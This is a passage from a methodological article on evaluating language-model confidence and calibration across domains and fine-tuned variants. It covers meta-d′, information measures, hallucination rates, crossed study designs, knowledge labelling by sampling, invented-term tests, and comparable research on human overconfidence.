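A difference in criterion between two domains doesn't prove that the model uses a different rule in each, because the criterion is measured from the midpoint between the average signals for right and wrong answers. Suppose wrong answers average 0 in both domains and the model always sets its threshold at 0.5. In medicine, right answers average 1, so the threshold is at the midpoint and the criterion is 0. In law, right answers average 2, so the midpoint is 1 and the criterion is −0.5, although the threshold hasn't moved. Comparisons of criteria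 are therefore safest between domains or variants with similar sensitivity.

### Meta-d′ and the two-way decision

A model that knows a subject well has more information for judging its own answers. *Meta-d′* allows for this in tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The model's *d′* is calculated from its answers, using the share of positive sentences that it calls positive and the share of negative ones that it calls positive. Meta-d′ is the *d′* that an ideal observer, which uses all the available evidence when rating its confidence, would need to produce the model's confidence ratings.

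To find meta-*d′*, the evaluator counts how often the model gave each confidence rating with right and with wrong answers, separately for the two responses. A fitting procedure then searches for the value of *d′* under which an ideal observer would be most likely to produce those counts, keeping its criterion in the same relative position as the model's. The ratio meta-*d′*/*d′* measures how efficiently the model's confidence ratings use the information behind its answers. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all of that information, while 0.7 means they miss some of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains further information between answering and rating.

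Servajean and Servajean gave three models at least 10,000 sentences for each of three tasks and asked for confidence from 1 to 5:

| Model | Task | *d′* | AUROC | meta-d′/*d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
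| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Medium | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Medium | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All three models appeared much better at judging their own answers on some tasks than on others when measured by AUROC. But AUROC closely followed *d′*, with a correlation of 0.9. The ratio showed no reliable difference between tasks for GPT-5 or DeepSeek, so an evaluator who relied on AUROC would have reported a domain effect that came largely from task performance. Mistral's ratio fell, which suggests a real difference in self-monitoring. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio on positive or negative sentences than Mistral had on speech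 or writing.

These tasks differ greatly from asking a model for a drug dose. Cacioli objects that an open-ended question has no two-way decision, and so no *d′* of the kind needed for the ratio of meta-d′ to *d′*. An evaluator can use "right" and "wrong" responses as the two alternatives, but then both measures come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences reflect unequal widths of the two signal curves. In a test of four models, ranking them by this ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by that inequality.

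Servajean and Servajean largely accept this. They say that relabelling is possible but may break the method's assumptions, and they recommend meta-d′ wherever the task allows it. The objection seems decisive for factual questions with free answers, because no amount of data can separate two quantities that come from one table, but it does not affect true two-way tasks. An evaluator could rewrite medical questions as choices between two doses and use the ratio, although such questions are less like real use, and few domains have close to 10,000 of them. Even in two-way tasks, later research has challenged the older view that the ratio is fully independent of *d′* and of a general tendency towards high confidence.

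### Measuring information instead

*Normalised metacognitive information* needs no two-way decision. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the stated confidence is known:

*I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H*(correct) is the entropy of correctness, which measures how unpredictable correctness is. (*H* does not stand for hit rate here.) With accuracy *A*, it equals −*A* log₂ *A* − (1 − *A*) log₂(1 − *A*), which is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.47 bits at 90%. *I* is *H*(correct) minus the average entropy left within each confidence bin.

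Suppose a model gets half its answers right. It states high confidence in half of all its answers, and it gets 80% of those right and 20% of the rest. Within each group, the entropy of correctness is 0.72 bits. Knowing the model's confidence therefore removes 0.28 of the original 1 bit, so the measure is 0.28. Model A from earlier would score 0, and Model B would score 1.

In small samples, chance patterns make uninformative confidence look informative. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the information that appears by chance. The measure also doesn't account for what the confidence values mean. A model that was always sure when wrong and hesitant when right would score 1, so an evaluator should report AUROC and a calibration measure alongside it.

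Dividing by *H*(correct) removes only part of the influence of accuracy. For the bolder model above, which firmly states 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, the measure falls from about 0.10 at 50% accuracy to 0.08 at 90% and 0.06 at 98%, even though sensitivity and criterion stay the same. The measure is undefined when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, *relative metainformation*, which compares the information with the lowest and highest amounts possible at the given accuracy. When there are more than two possible answers, this alternative requires either the probabilities that a model gives to all of them or enough data to estimate how often each is true, and a model that gives only one free-form answer and one confidence value provides neither.

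### Hallucination rate and the questions left over

The measures so far need a confidence value. Hallucination rate needs only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The factual benchmark AA-Omniscience uses this rate. Knowledge can still affect the rate, although it appears to show only what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which is its appeal. Each model has a different set of questions it doesn't know, and that set changes as the model's knowledge grows.

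A model's hallucination rate can change with its knowledge even when its disposition to answer or abstain stays the same. Suppose a base model answers medical questions that feel familiar and abstains on the rest. Out of 100 questions, it answers 40 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions, is 20 out of 60, or 33%. If medical training teaches it the answers to 30 of the unfamiliar questions and it follows the same rule, it still gets 20 wrong but abstains on only 10, so its rate doubles to 67%. If the training instead corrects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, the rate falls to 5 out of 45, or 11%.

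The likely direction in practice is unclear. The questions that a more knowledgeable model still fails may be near misses, which are hard to recognise as errors, or obscure questions, on which abstaining is easy. Comparing both versions on the questions that neither answered correctly removes the difference in this example. On the 30 questions that the first fine-tune still fails, the base model's rate is also 67%.

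Caution can also distort the rate. If the base model abstained on 10 of the questions it knows, its rate would fall from 33% to 29%, even though it would make just as many mistakes and be less useful. The false-alarm rate in signal detection theory has a related weakness, because it covers only wrong answers, and a model that knows more gets different questions wrong.

### Numbers on a scale

All the numerical measures depend on a model using the confidence scale in roughly the same way from one test to the next. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and got 79% of those right.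 GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and it got 85% of those questions right.

A model that nearly always states 95 behaves much like Model A, so its ECE mostly reflects how hard the questions are. Most bins are nearly empty, and moving their boundaries slightly can change the result. Right and wrong answers also often get the same confidence, and these ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. If the model states 95 in both law and medicine, this may look like a general disposition when it is partly a habit of writing certain numbers. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's answers were multiples of five.

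When Dai and Wang replaced the 0–100 scale with 0–20, the ratio meta-d′/*d′* rose for all seven models compared, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. With a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The exact sizes of these changes are doubtful, because the two parts of the ratio were both calculated from confidence on right and wrong answers, a procedure Cacioli criticises. The clustering doesn't depend on that calculation. At the least, an evaluator should use one scale for every domain and variant, and look at the raw distribution of answers before calculating anything.

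Steyvers and colleagues also tried a method that needs no confidence scale. They showed a model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. If we count only the pairs where the model answered exactly one question correctly, the share in which it had picked that question is a form of AUROC.

### Words in place of numbers

Hedging words might avoid the problem with numbers if a phrase such as "fairly certain" went with the same accuracy everywhere. The model wouldn't have to use the phrase as a person would, because an evaluator could learn what accuracy it indicated. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven question sets, including medical exams and case law. They scored each phrase by the accuracy of the answers containing it. GPT-4o, for example, used "fairly certain"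 in 31 answers to one set of yes/no questions and got 20 right, so the phrase scored about 65% on that set.

These values worked fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average ECE of 8.2 points. On other sets the error rose to 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for confidence that the models stated as numbers. The order of the phrases also changed between sets. The correlation between their rankings on different sets averaged only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time, and the best model reached 0.37. The average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times, so rare phrases do not explain the instability.

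How often answers containing a given phrase were correct largely followed the model's accuracy on the whole question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. This would be expected if a model kept using the same phrases as the questions got harder, so it is compatible with a fixed habit of expression and changing knowledge. It also means that counting hedges can't show which domain a model handles more honestly. If answers marked "fairly certain" are correct 65% of the time on trivia and 45% of the time on case law, a model that uses the phrase equally often in both gives lawyers a less reliable assurance.

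## How does a study that crosses model variants with domains work?

In a *crossed design*, every model variant answers questions from every domain. The smallest version has two variants and two domains. Here an invented base model and a copy of it with extra medical training answer the same medical and legal questions:

| Variant | Confidence in medicine | Accuracy in medicine | Confidence in law | Accuracy in law |
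|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| Medical fine-tune | 88% | 75% | 86% | 58% |

The base model is 20 points overconfident in both medicine and law. The medical fine-tune is 13 points overconfident in medicine and 28 in law, so medical training seems to have reduced overconfidence in medicine but increased it in law.

But stated confidence rose by 8 points in both domains. The difference came from accuracy, which rose by 15 points in medicine and stayed the same in law. Training made the model express more confidence in general, but it added knowledge only in medicine.

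An *interaction* is the part of a result that is specific to one pairing of variant and domain. Here it is the change in medicine minus the change in law. The interaction is −7 − 8 = −15 points for the overconfidence score, zero for stated confidence, and 15 points for accuracy. The apparent domain effect on overconfidence is therefore the accuracy interaction with its sign reversed.

However, part of the fine-tuned model's 8-point rise in confidence about medicine may be justified, because fine-tuning added to its medical knowledge. How much is justified depends on how strongly the model's confidence responds to its knowledge.

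### An equation for stated confidence

An evaluator can estimate that response by fitting an equation to the individual answers:

stated confidence = overall mean + variant effect + domain effect + interaction + *b* × *p*

Here *p* is the variant's chance of answering that question correctly, which the evaluator can estimate by asking it the question many times. The slope *b* is how many points confidence rises for each one-point rise in *p*.

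The variant effect is extra confidence that one variant shows in every domain, compared with other variants that are equally likely to be right. A general disposition would appear as a variant effect. The domain effect is extra confidence that all variants show in one domain. The interaction is extra confidence that one variant shows in one domain, for example because it copies the firm tone of its medical training texts only when the subject is medicine.

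If confidence simply follows knowledge, *b* × *p* accounts for all the differences and the other effects are zero. If a model also needs that knowledge to spot its mistakes, extra confidence, and perhaps a flatter slope, should appear in each variant's weakest domains and shrink as training adds the missing knowledge. An interaction can therefore rule out the knowledge explanation only if it appears where knowledge hasn't changed.

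With a slope of 0.4, the medical fine-tune should give these results:

| What training changed | Confidence in medicine | Confidence in law | Overconfidence in medicine | Overconfidence in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge only | 86% | 78% | +11 | +20 |
| Medical knowledge, plus 8 points of confidence everywhere | 94% | 86% | +19 | +28 |
| Medical knowledge, plus 8 points of confidence in medicine | 94% | 78% | +19 | +20 |

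In the last row, the overconfidence scores are almost the same as the base model's, although training made the model sound more confident only about medicine. So the score can fail to show a domain-specific change, and it can also show one that didn't happen.

The fine-tune's actual figures, 88% and 86%, match none of the rows. At a slope of 0.4, its confidence is 2 points higher in medicine than its new knowledge explains, and 8 points higher in law. The law figure is the same at any slope, because the fine-tune gained no new knowledge there. For a slope of *b*, the interaction in this example is −15 × *b*. It is zero if confidence doesn't depend on knowledge, −6 at a slope of 0.4, and −15 at a slope of 1. The overconfidence score implies a slope of 1, because it subtracts accuracy from confidence.

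The four averages can't show which slope is right. The base model's confidence and accuracy are both 2 points higher in medicine than in law. This fits a slope of 1, but it also fits a slope of 0 with a small domain effect. The evaluator has to check individual questions to see whether the model is more confident on those it nearly always gets right than on those it usually gets wrong.

The equation also assumes that every variant has the same slope, which is often false. Suppose one variant's confidence is 40 + 0.6*p* and another's is 70 + 0.1*p*. Both state 76% when they have a 60% chance of being right. The second is more confident than the first on harder questions and less confident on easier ones, so neither is more confident across all questions. An evaluator can let the slope differ by variant and domain, then compare variants at a fixed value of *p*.

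Another assumption is that a rise of 8 points means the same thing anywhere on the scale. A rise from 90% to 98% removes four fifths of the stated doubt, while a rise from 50% to 58% removes about a sixth. On a log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for probabilities, the first rise is about five times as large as the second. Whether an interaction appears can therefore depend on the scale. An interaction is more convincing when confidence rises in one domain and falls in the other.

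### Noise that looks like a domain effect

Suppose a model follows one rule everywhere, stating a confidence of 50% plus half its chance of being right, *p*. Its average *p* is 80% in law and 40% in medicine, so it states 90% and 70% on average, and knowledge explains the whole difference. The evaluator has asked each question only twice, and half of the variation in the estimates of *p* within each domain is random error. That error is unrelated to the model's stated confidence, so the estimated slope is 0.25 instead of 0.5, which explains only 10 of the 20 points between the domains. The other 10 look like a domain effect, as if the model were too sure of itself in law.

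The same error can create a false interaction when one variant knows more than another. If a model's true chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, estimating them from *k* answers per question shrinks the slope to *k*/(*k* + 2) of its true value, which is a third for one answer, half for two, and 83% for ten.

Evaluators should also use separate samples of answers to estimate knowledge and to measure confidence. Otherwise a lucky answer counts on both sides of the comparison, which produces the regression artefact. Separate samples don't restore the slope by themselves, but the evaluator can split the knowledge answers into two halves, giving two estimates of each chance, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Within a domain, the slope is then

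*b* = cov(confidence, *p*₁) / cov(*p*₂, *p*₁).

Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so it drops out on average.

### When the questions are responsible

If unrelated models all do badly in the same domain, the cause may be the questions. Cacioli tested each of four small open models, from three developers, on six subject areas of a trivia test. The study measured confidence by the probability of the generated text. For all four models, this confidence was least informative about whether answers were correct in science and technology, as measured by normalised metacognitive information. Models in general may judge their scientific knowledge poorly, or these 634 questions may be unusually deceptive. Testing the models on science questions from another source would help to distinguish these explanations.

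Two of the models were true variants, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. On the same measure, the base version scored 0.256 in science and 0.269 in sport, while the tuned version scored 0.140 and 0.350. A property shared by all science questions can't explain why the tuned version did worse than the base version in science but better in sport. This looks like a real interaction between variant and domain, though it concerns the internal signal rather than the model's output to the user.

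Some questions raise every variant's confidence because they look familiar. An evaluator can allow for this by adding a *random effect* for each question, which treats the question's effect on confidence as a random draw from the effects of all the questions the domain could have supplied. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and each domain has 25 questions. The difference in average confidence between the two domains then has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many answers the evaluator collects. If ten variants answer each question ten times, treating the 2,500 answers per domain as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 points. Comparisons between variants are less affected because the variants answer the same questions.

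*Accuracy-matched subsets* are simpler. The evaluator keeps only the medical questions that the base model and the fine-tune are about equally likely to answer correctly, which are the ones the training did not affect. If the fine-tune is still 8 points more confident on these questions, new knowledge does not explain the difference, and the slope no longer matters. The evaluator can also compare domains by choosing legal and medical questions that a variant answers correctly equally often.

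Matching is also vulnerable to regression to the mean, so the evaluator should choose the subset using one batch of answers and check the match with another. The questions that training did not affect may be mostly very easy or nearly impossible, so results on them may not hold for the rest of medicine.

*Item response models*, which test developers use to compare people who took different exams, estimate each variant's ability θ in a domain together with the difficulty β of each question. In the simplest version,

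chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A variant has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. Because every variant's answers help to estimate difficulty, the estimated chance can be less noisy than one based on a few answers by a single variant. But the method needs many variants, and it assumes that the same questions are hard for all of them. If medical training taught a model only about the heart, the equation would spread the improvement across all medical questions, underestimating the model's chances on heart questions and making justified confidence there look excessive.

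### Variants that differ in more than one way

Besides learning medical content, a medical fine-tune has had more training than its base model, perhaps on text with a different tone, and it may write longer answers. To help separate these effects, the evaluator trains a *control fine-tune*, which is another copy of the base model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, such as gardening manuals, with the same settings and answer format. If the control's confidence in law rises from 78% to 84%, then 6 points of the medical fine-tune's 8-point rise come from further training of any kind, and at most 2 come from the medical content.

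*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* compared base models with versions trained on one programming language or on eight, but had no control trained on unrelated text, so it can't separate the effect of specialising from that of further training. Steyvers and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training each model on its own most frequent answers, right or wrong. Accuracy barely changed, so *b* × *p* stayed almost constant, and they could attribute changes in stated confidence to expression.

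Differences in writing style can mislead a grader too. Cacioli's automatic grader often rejected a right answer when the model put it inside a longer sentence. Compared with human graders, it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. In earlier versions of the study, the four models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most. The reverse pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another. The survey by Liu and colleagues relied on an earlier version for its evidence that models' self-monitoring varies by domain. That finding held after the correction, but a medical fine-tune that had only become wordier could easily have looked overconfident under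 the old grader.

### Is overconfidence a trait in people?

Psychologists use a crossed design with people in place of model variants. If the people who are most overconfident about history also tend to be the most overconfident about sport, overconfidence looks like a trait. Only people's positions relative to one another matter, so the trait can still exist even though everyone may be worse calibrated on sport.

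Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used methods designed to remove the statistical artefacts that imperfect judgment makes inevitable. They found that overconfidence varied with the domain but not systematically with difficulty. People showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions and a great deal when they gave ranges for unknown quantities. There were also stable differences between people, whose overconfidence on different tests correlated at around 0.5.

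Other correlations are lower. Bornstein and Zickafoose wanted to know whether a court could judge an eyewitness's confidence from performance in another domain. Overconfidence about eyewitness memory correlated with overconfidence about general knowledge at only about 0.3, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, are more sceptical. They had 381 baseball fans predict ten games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess ten people's weights, then estimate how many they had got right. The average correlation in overconfidence between tasks was only 0.12. But a score based on ten questions is very noisy. The fans' baseball scores varied no more than coin flips would have, and this luck accounted for about half the variation in their overconfidence on that task, which must have lowered the correlations.

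The same people were much more consistent in how precisely they thought they knew the other participants' scores, with an average correlation of 0.68 between tasks. This consistency may come partly from habits in how people fill in the form. Everyone had the same benchmark for accuracy, so the correlation measures only how consistently people expressed their certainty. When another group expressed certainty about a single estimate through a rating, a bet, a range and a set of probabilities, the average correlation between these measures was just 0.11.

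In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) accept that single measures tend to correlate only modestly, but find a stable common core when they analyse many together. This can happen because averaging more tests reduces the effect of luck. If single tests correlate at 0.12, the average of three has a reliability of only 0.29, while the average of 20 reaches 0.73. They also found that differences in overconfidence remained when they chose tasks on which people's accuracy was as unrelated as possible. Overconfidence therefore seems likely to be a trait, but one too weak to measure well with a short test in a single domain.

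People also differ in how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues gave 181 students four two-choice tasks, covering memory for word pairs, general knowledge, visual perception and mental manipulation of letters and numbers. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 for average confidence and from 0.28 to 0.69 for the ratio meta-d′/*d*′, which adjusts for task performance. Five of the six correlations for the ratio were reliably above zero.

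Each task had only 40 questions, so a ratio calculated separately for each student was very noisy, and the correlations between such ratios were only 0.05 to 0.25. Mazancieux and colleagues instead fitted a *hierarchical model*, which estimates everyone's ratios and the correlations between tasks together. The model pulls uncertain individual ratios towards the group average and accounts for that uncertainty when estimating the correlations. In simulations, this method recovered the true correlations better than separate calculations did when each task had 40 questions, but not when it had 400.

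Earlier studies disagreed about whether metacognitive ability carries over between domains. Marion Rouault and colleagues' *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (2018) combined previous studies and found that it carried over between perceptual tasks, but the evidence for a link between perception and memory was unclear. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, suggest that question format is one reason for the disagreement. A study that found a link between memory and vision used two-choice questions for both, while one that found none mixed two-choice with yes/no questions.

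### How many questions, variants and domains?

If each variant answered a different set of 100 questions per domain, the 15-point interaction in accuracy from the opening example would have a standard error of 9.6 points, so it could easily be chance. Giving both variants the same questions makes the estimate much more precise. If the fine-tune gains 20 right answers and loses 5 in medicine, and gains 5 and loses 5 in law, the standard error falls to 5.7 points. With 400 questions per domain and gains and losses at the same rates, it would be 2.9 points.

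Asking each variant more questions doesn't make up for having too few variants. With two variants, the correlation between their overconfidence in law and in medicine is always 1 or −1 (unless they tie), because a straight line fits any two points. With 11 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.26 to 0.81. With the 181 people whom Mazancieux and colleagues tested, the interval for the same correlation would run from 0.27 to 0.52. Models also share training data and methods, so 11 of them may provide less information than 11 unrelated people.

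This went wrong in the code study. It reports a correlation of 0.775 between its measure of overestimation and accuracy, both across 37 programming languages and across six models, and gives the same p-value for both, about 2 in 100 million. That p-value fits 37 languages, but with only six models, a correlation of 0.775 would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Even a strong correlation across domains may come from accuracy alone. Suppose four models always state 85% confidence, and get 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of questions right in both law and medicine. Their overconfidence scores correlate perfectly between the two domains, although all four state the same confidence. Larger models tend to be more accurate in most subjects, so the evaluator should remove the part of confidence that *b* × *p* explains and correlate what remains.

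Two domains are also too few to show that a variant has a general trait. Medicine and law both have professional exams and formal textbooks, so a variant that sounds too sure in both may have learned an exam style. Adding cooking, film and a rare programming language would test whether it also sounds too sure in subjects less tied to exams.

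## How can a test control what a model knows?

When a medical fine-tune sounds more confident than its base model, an evaluator has to find out how much of the extra confidence its extra knowledge justifies. The evaluator can measure what each variant knows about each question, or write questions that all variants know equally much or equally little about, such as questions about things that don't exist.

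### Labelling questions by repeated sampling

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably a model could answer them. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" and put each one to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, after ten different sets of four example questions. With each set they recorded one answer built from the model's most probable words and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. Their method, SliCK, gives four labels:

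| Label | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten sets | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some sets | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The Unknown label held up well. After training on other questions, the model still got at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions right.

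An evaluator can label each question separately for the base model and the fine-tune, then compare their confidence on questions that have the same label for both. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. This gives a clear contrast but drops the questions a model sometimes gets right, where a well-calibrated model would state intermediate confidence.

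The labels can only be as accurate as the grading. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not exactly match the reference answer, ten were paraphrases of it or differed only in how specific they were.

Sampling can also miss knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier to score possible answers using a model's internal activity. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A user would never see that knowledge, but it could still affect the model's confidence.

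### Why consistent answers can be consistently wrong

The Unknown label covers both guesses and firm mistakes. When PaLM 2-S was asked where Benedict is, its answers varied between Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas (the reference answer was Hubbard County). If it had answered Louisiana all 170 times, the label would still have been Unknown, but the answers would have shown no sign of doubt.

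Agreement between samples is not reliable evidence that a model knows an answer, although evaluators without an answer key sometimes treat it that way. Sampling reveals only errors that vary from one sample to the next, and a model that has learned a false association can repeat the same error in every sample.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors. A standard measure of agreement separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. A second model can help, because Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions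 where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

The problem is worse when the variants differ in how they were tuned. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, measuring confidence by the probability of the generated text. Of the tuned models' wrong answers generated with at least 95% probability, 68.4% recurred identically in ten samples. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones. An evaluator who counted stable answers as knowledge would therefore overestimate what the tuned models know. Their accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower than that of their base models.

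*Relational knowledge probes* avoid sampling by giving the model a fixed set of possible facts, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used 7,731 facts of this kind to measure calibration as well as accuracy, and found most models overconfident. The calibration error of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was 19 points with one wording, but 5 points when they averaged its confidence in the chosen answer over five wordings, counting zero whenever a wording produced a different answer. The confidence measures are mostly internal probabilities, so they are more useful for estimating what a model knows than for measuring what it tells a user. Calibration also improved with more answer options, so an evaluator should offer the same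 number in every domain.

### Asking about things that do not exist

No model can know the traits of a made-up bacterium. Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models about 200 fabricated names for *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a project hosted by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany. The names were of four types, with 50 of each: two English words ("Blue Apple"), two Latin words ("Corpus magnum"), a real genus with an invented species name ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and an invented genus with a real species name ("Pseudobacterium coli"). The models rated their own knowledge as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also let them answer "NA".

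The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of prompts, and the weakest in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as fabrication, the range is about 0.5% to 92%, but that figure is harder to interpret. One prompt had no "NA" option, so "limited" was the most cautious label. "Limited" may also be an honest answer about Escherichia phantasmus, since a model can know something about Escherichia. The test scores only these labels, so it doesn't show what a model would write if asked to describe the bacterium.

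A model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on invented names. To catch this, Münch and colleagues also asked about thousands of real species and compared each model's ratings with the number of Google results for each name. A model that rates its knowledge as low for every species would show no relationship between its ratings and the number of results. But a model that rates its knowledge one level too high for every species would have the same correlation as one that rates it correctly. The comparison also doesn't test whether the model's beliefs about a species are true.

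For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names in many domains by recombining parts of real ones, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as existing, so some of the names may be real, but removing the flagged names did not change the findings. *HalluLens* (2025) instead checks its invented animals, plants and medicines against a fixed reference list, which is simpler but only works where such a list exists.

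Six models treated invented concepts as real in 16.2% of answers when Jung and Gonen asked whether the concepts existed, but in 33.4% when they asked what the concepts meant. Because of this effect of wording, an evaluator who asks "Does this drug exist?" in medicine and "What does this doctrine mean?" in law would probably find a difference between domains even if the model's disposition were the same in both.

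Jung and Gonen also compared specialised models with their base models on invented terms from the specialised model's own field. The hallucination rate is simply the share of questions on which the model didn't abstain, because there is no right answer to give:

| Field | Base model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
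| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

BioMistral and SaulLM had no more knowledge of the invented terms than Mistral, so greater knowledge of real medicine or law can't explain why they fabricated more. But the design was not crossed, so it can't rule out that SaulLM also fabricates more about medicine, in which case its legal training made it more prone to fabricate in general.

Knowledge can still affect the results because a model that knows a field well may spot fakes more easily, which could partly explain MedGemma's improvement. A model may also reject any name that sounds odd. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) controls for this with real questions about obscure places such as Nauru and places whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu. Even when a model abstains, it may add false information about something related, as happened in 17% of 64 abstentions that Jung and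 Gonen checked by hand.

### Over-claiming in people

For decades, psychologists have used invented terms to detect people who exaggerate their knowledge. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire with 150 items in ten subjects, from fine arts to physical sciences. In each subject, 12 items are real and three are invented. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

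The method uses signal detection theory to separate knowledge from bias. A hit is a claim to know a real item, and a false alarm is a claim to know an invented one. Suppose two models both claim to know 16% of invented terms, but the first claims to know 84% of real terms and the second 50%. A test with only invented terms would score them equally. By the formulas given earlier, the first model has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0, while the second has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of +0.5. The second is more reluctant to claim knowledge, but the first makes no more false claims because it is better at telling real terms from invented ones.

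In a preliminary study of 44 students, people who over-claimed in one subject tended to do so in the others. Their bias scores were also fairly stable over eight weeks, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests a general disposition, although the sample was small. But Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought themselves expert in a subject claimed more knowledge of it that they could not have had. So over-claiming may be partly a general trait but also vary with how expert someone feels in each subject.

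According to *Vocabulary overclaiming*, the choice of invented terms affects how many people claim to know them. People may also exaggerate their knowledge of real terms, so the paper recommends testing that knowledge too. An evaluator can test a model's knowledge by asking it to define the terms. The terms also have to be hard enough. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), the researchers stopped using an over-claiming questionnaire because GPT scored perfectly on it the first two times.

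### Events after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised the result of an election held after its training data ended. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All were settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models.

The models' training data didn't include the outcomes, but it didn't give them all the same evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's data ended in April 2025 and GPT-5.2's in October 2025, so GPT-5.2's could have included six more months of news. The domains also differed in difficulty. Always answering "no" would have been right for 79% of the election questions but only 40% of the questions about companies. Each question also has only one outcome, which doesn't show how likely that outcome was, whereas the life tables behind LifeEval give a true probability.

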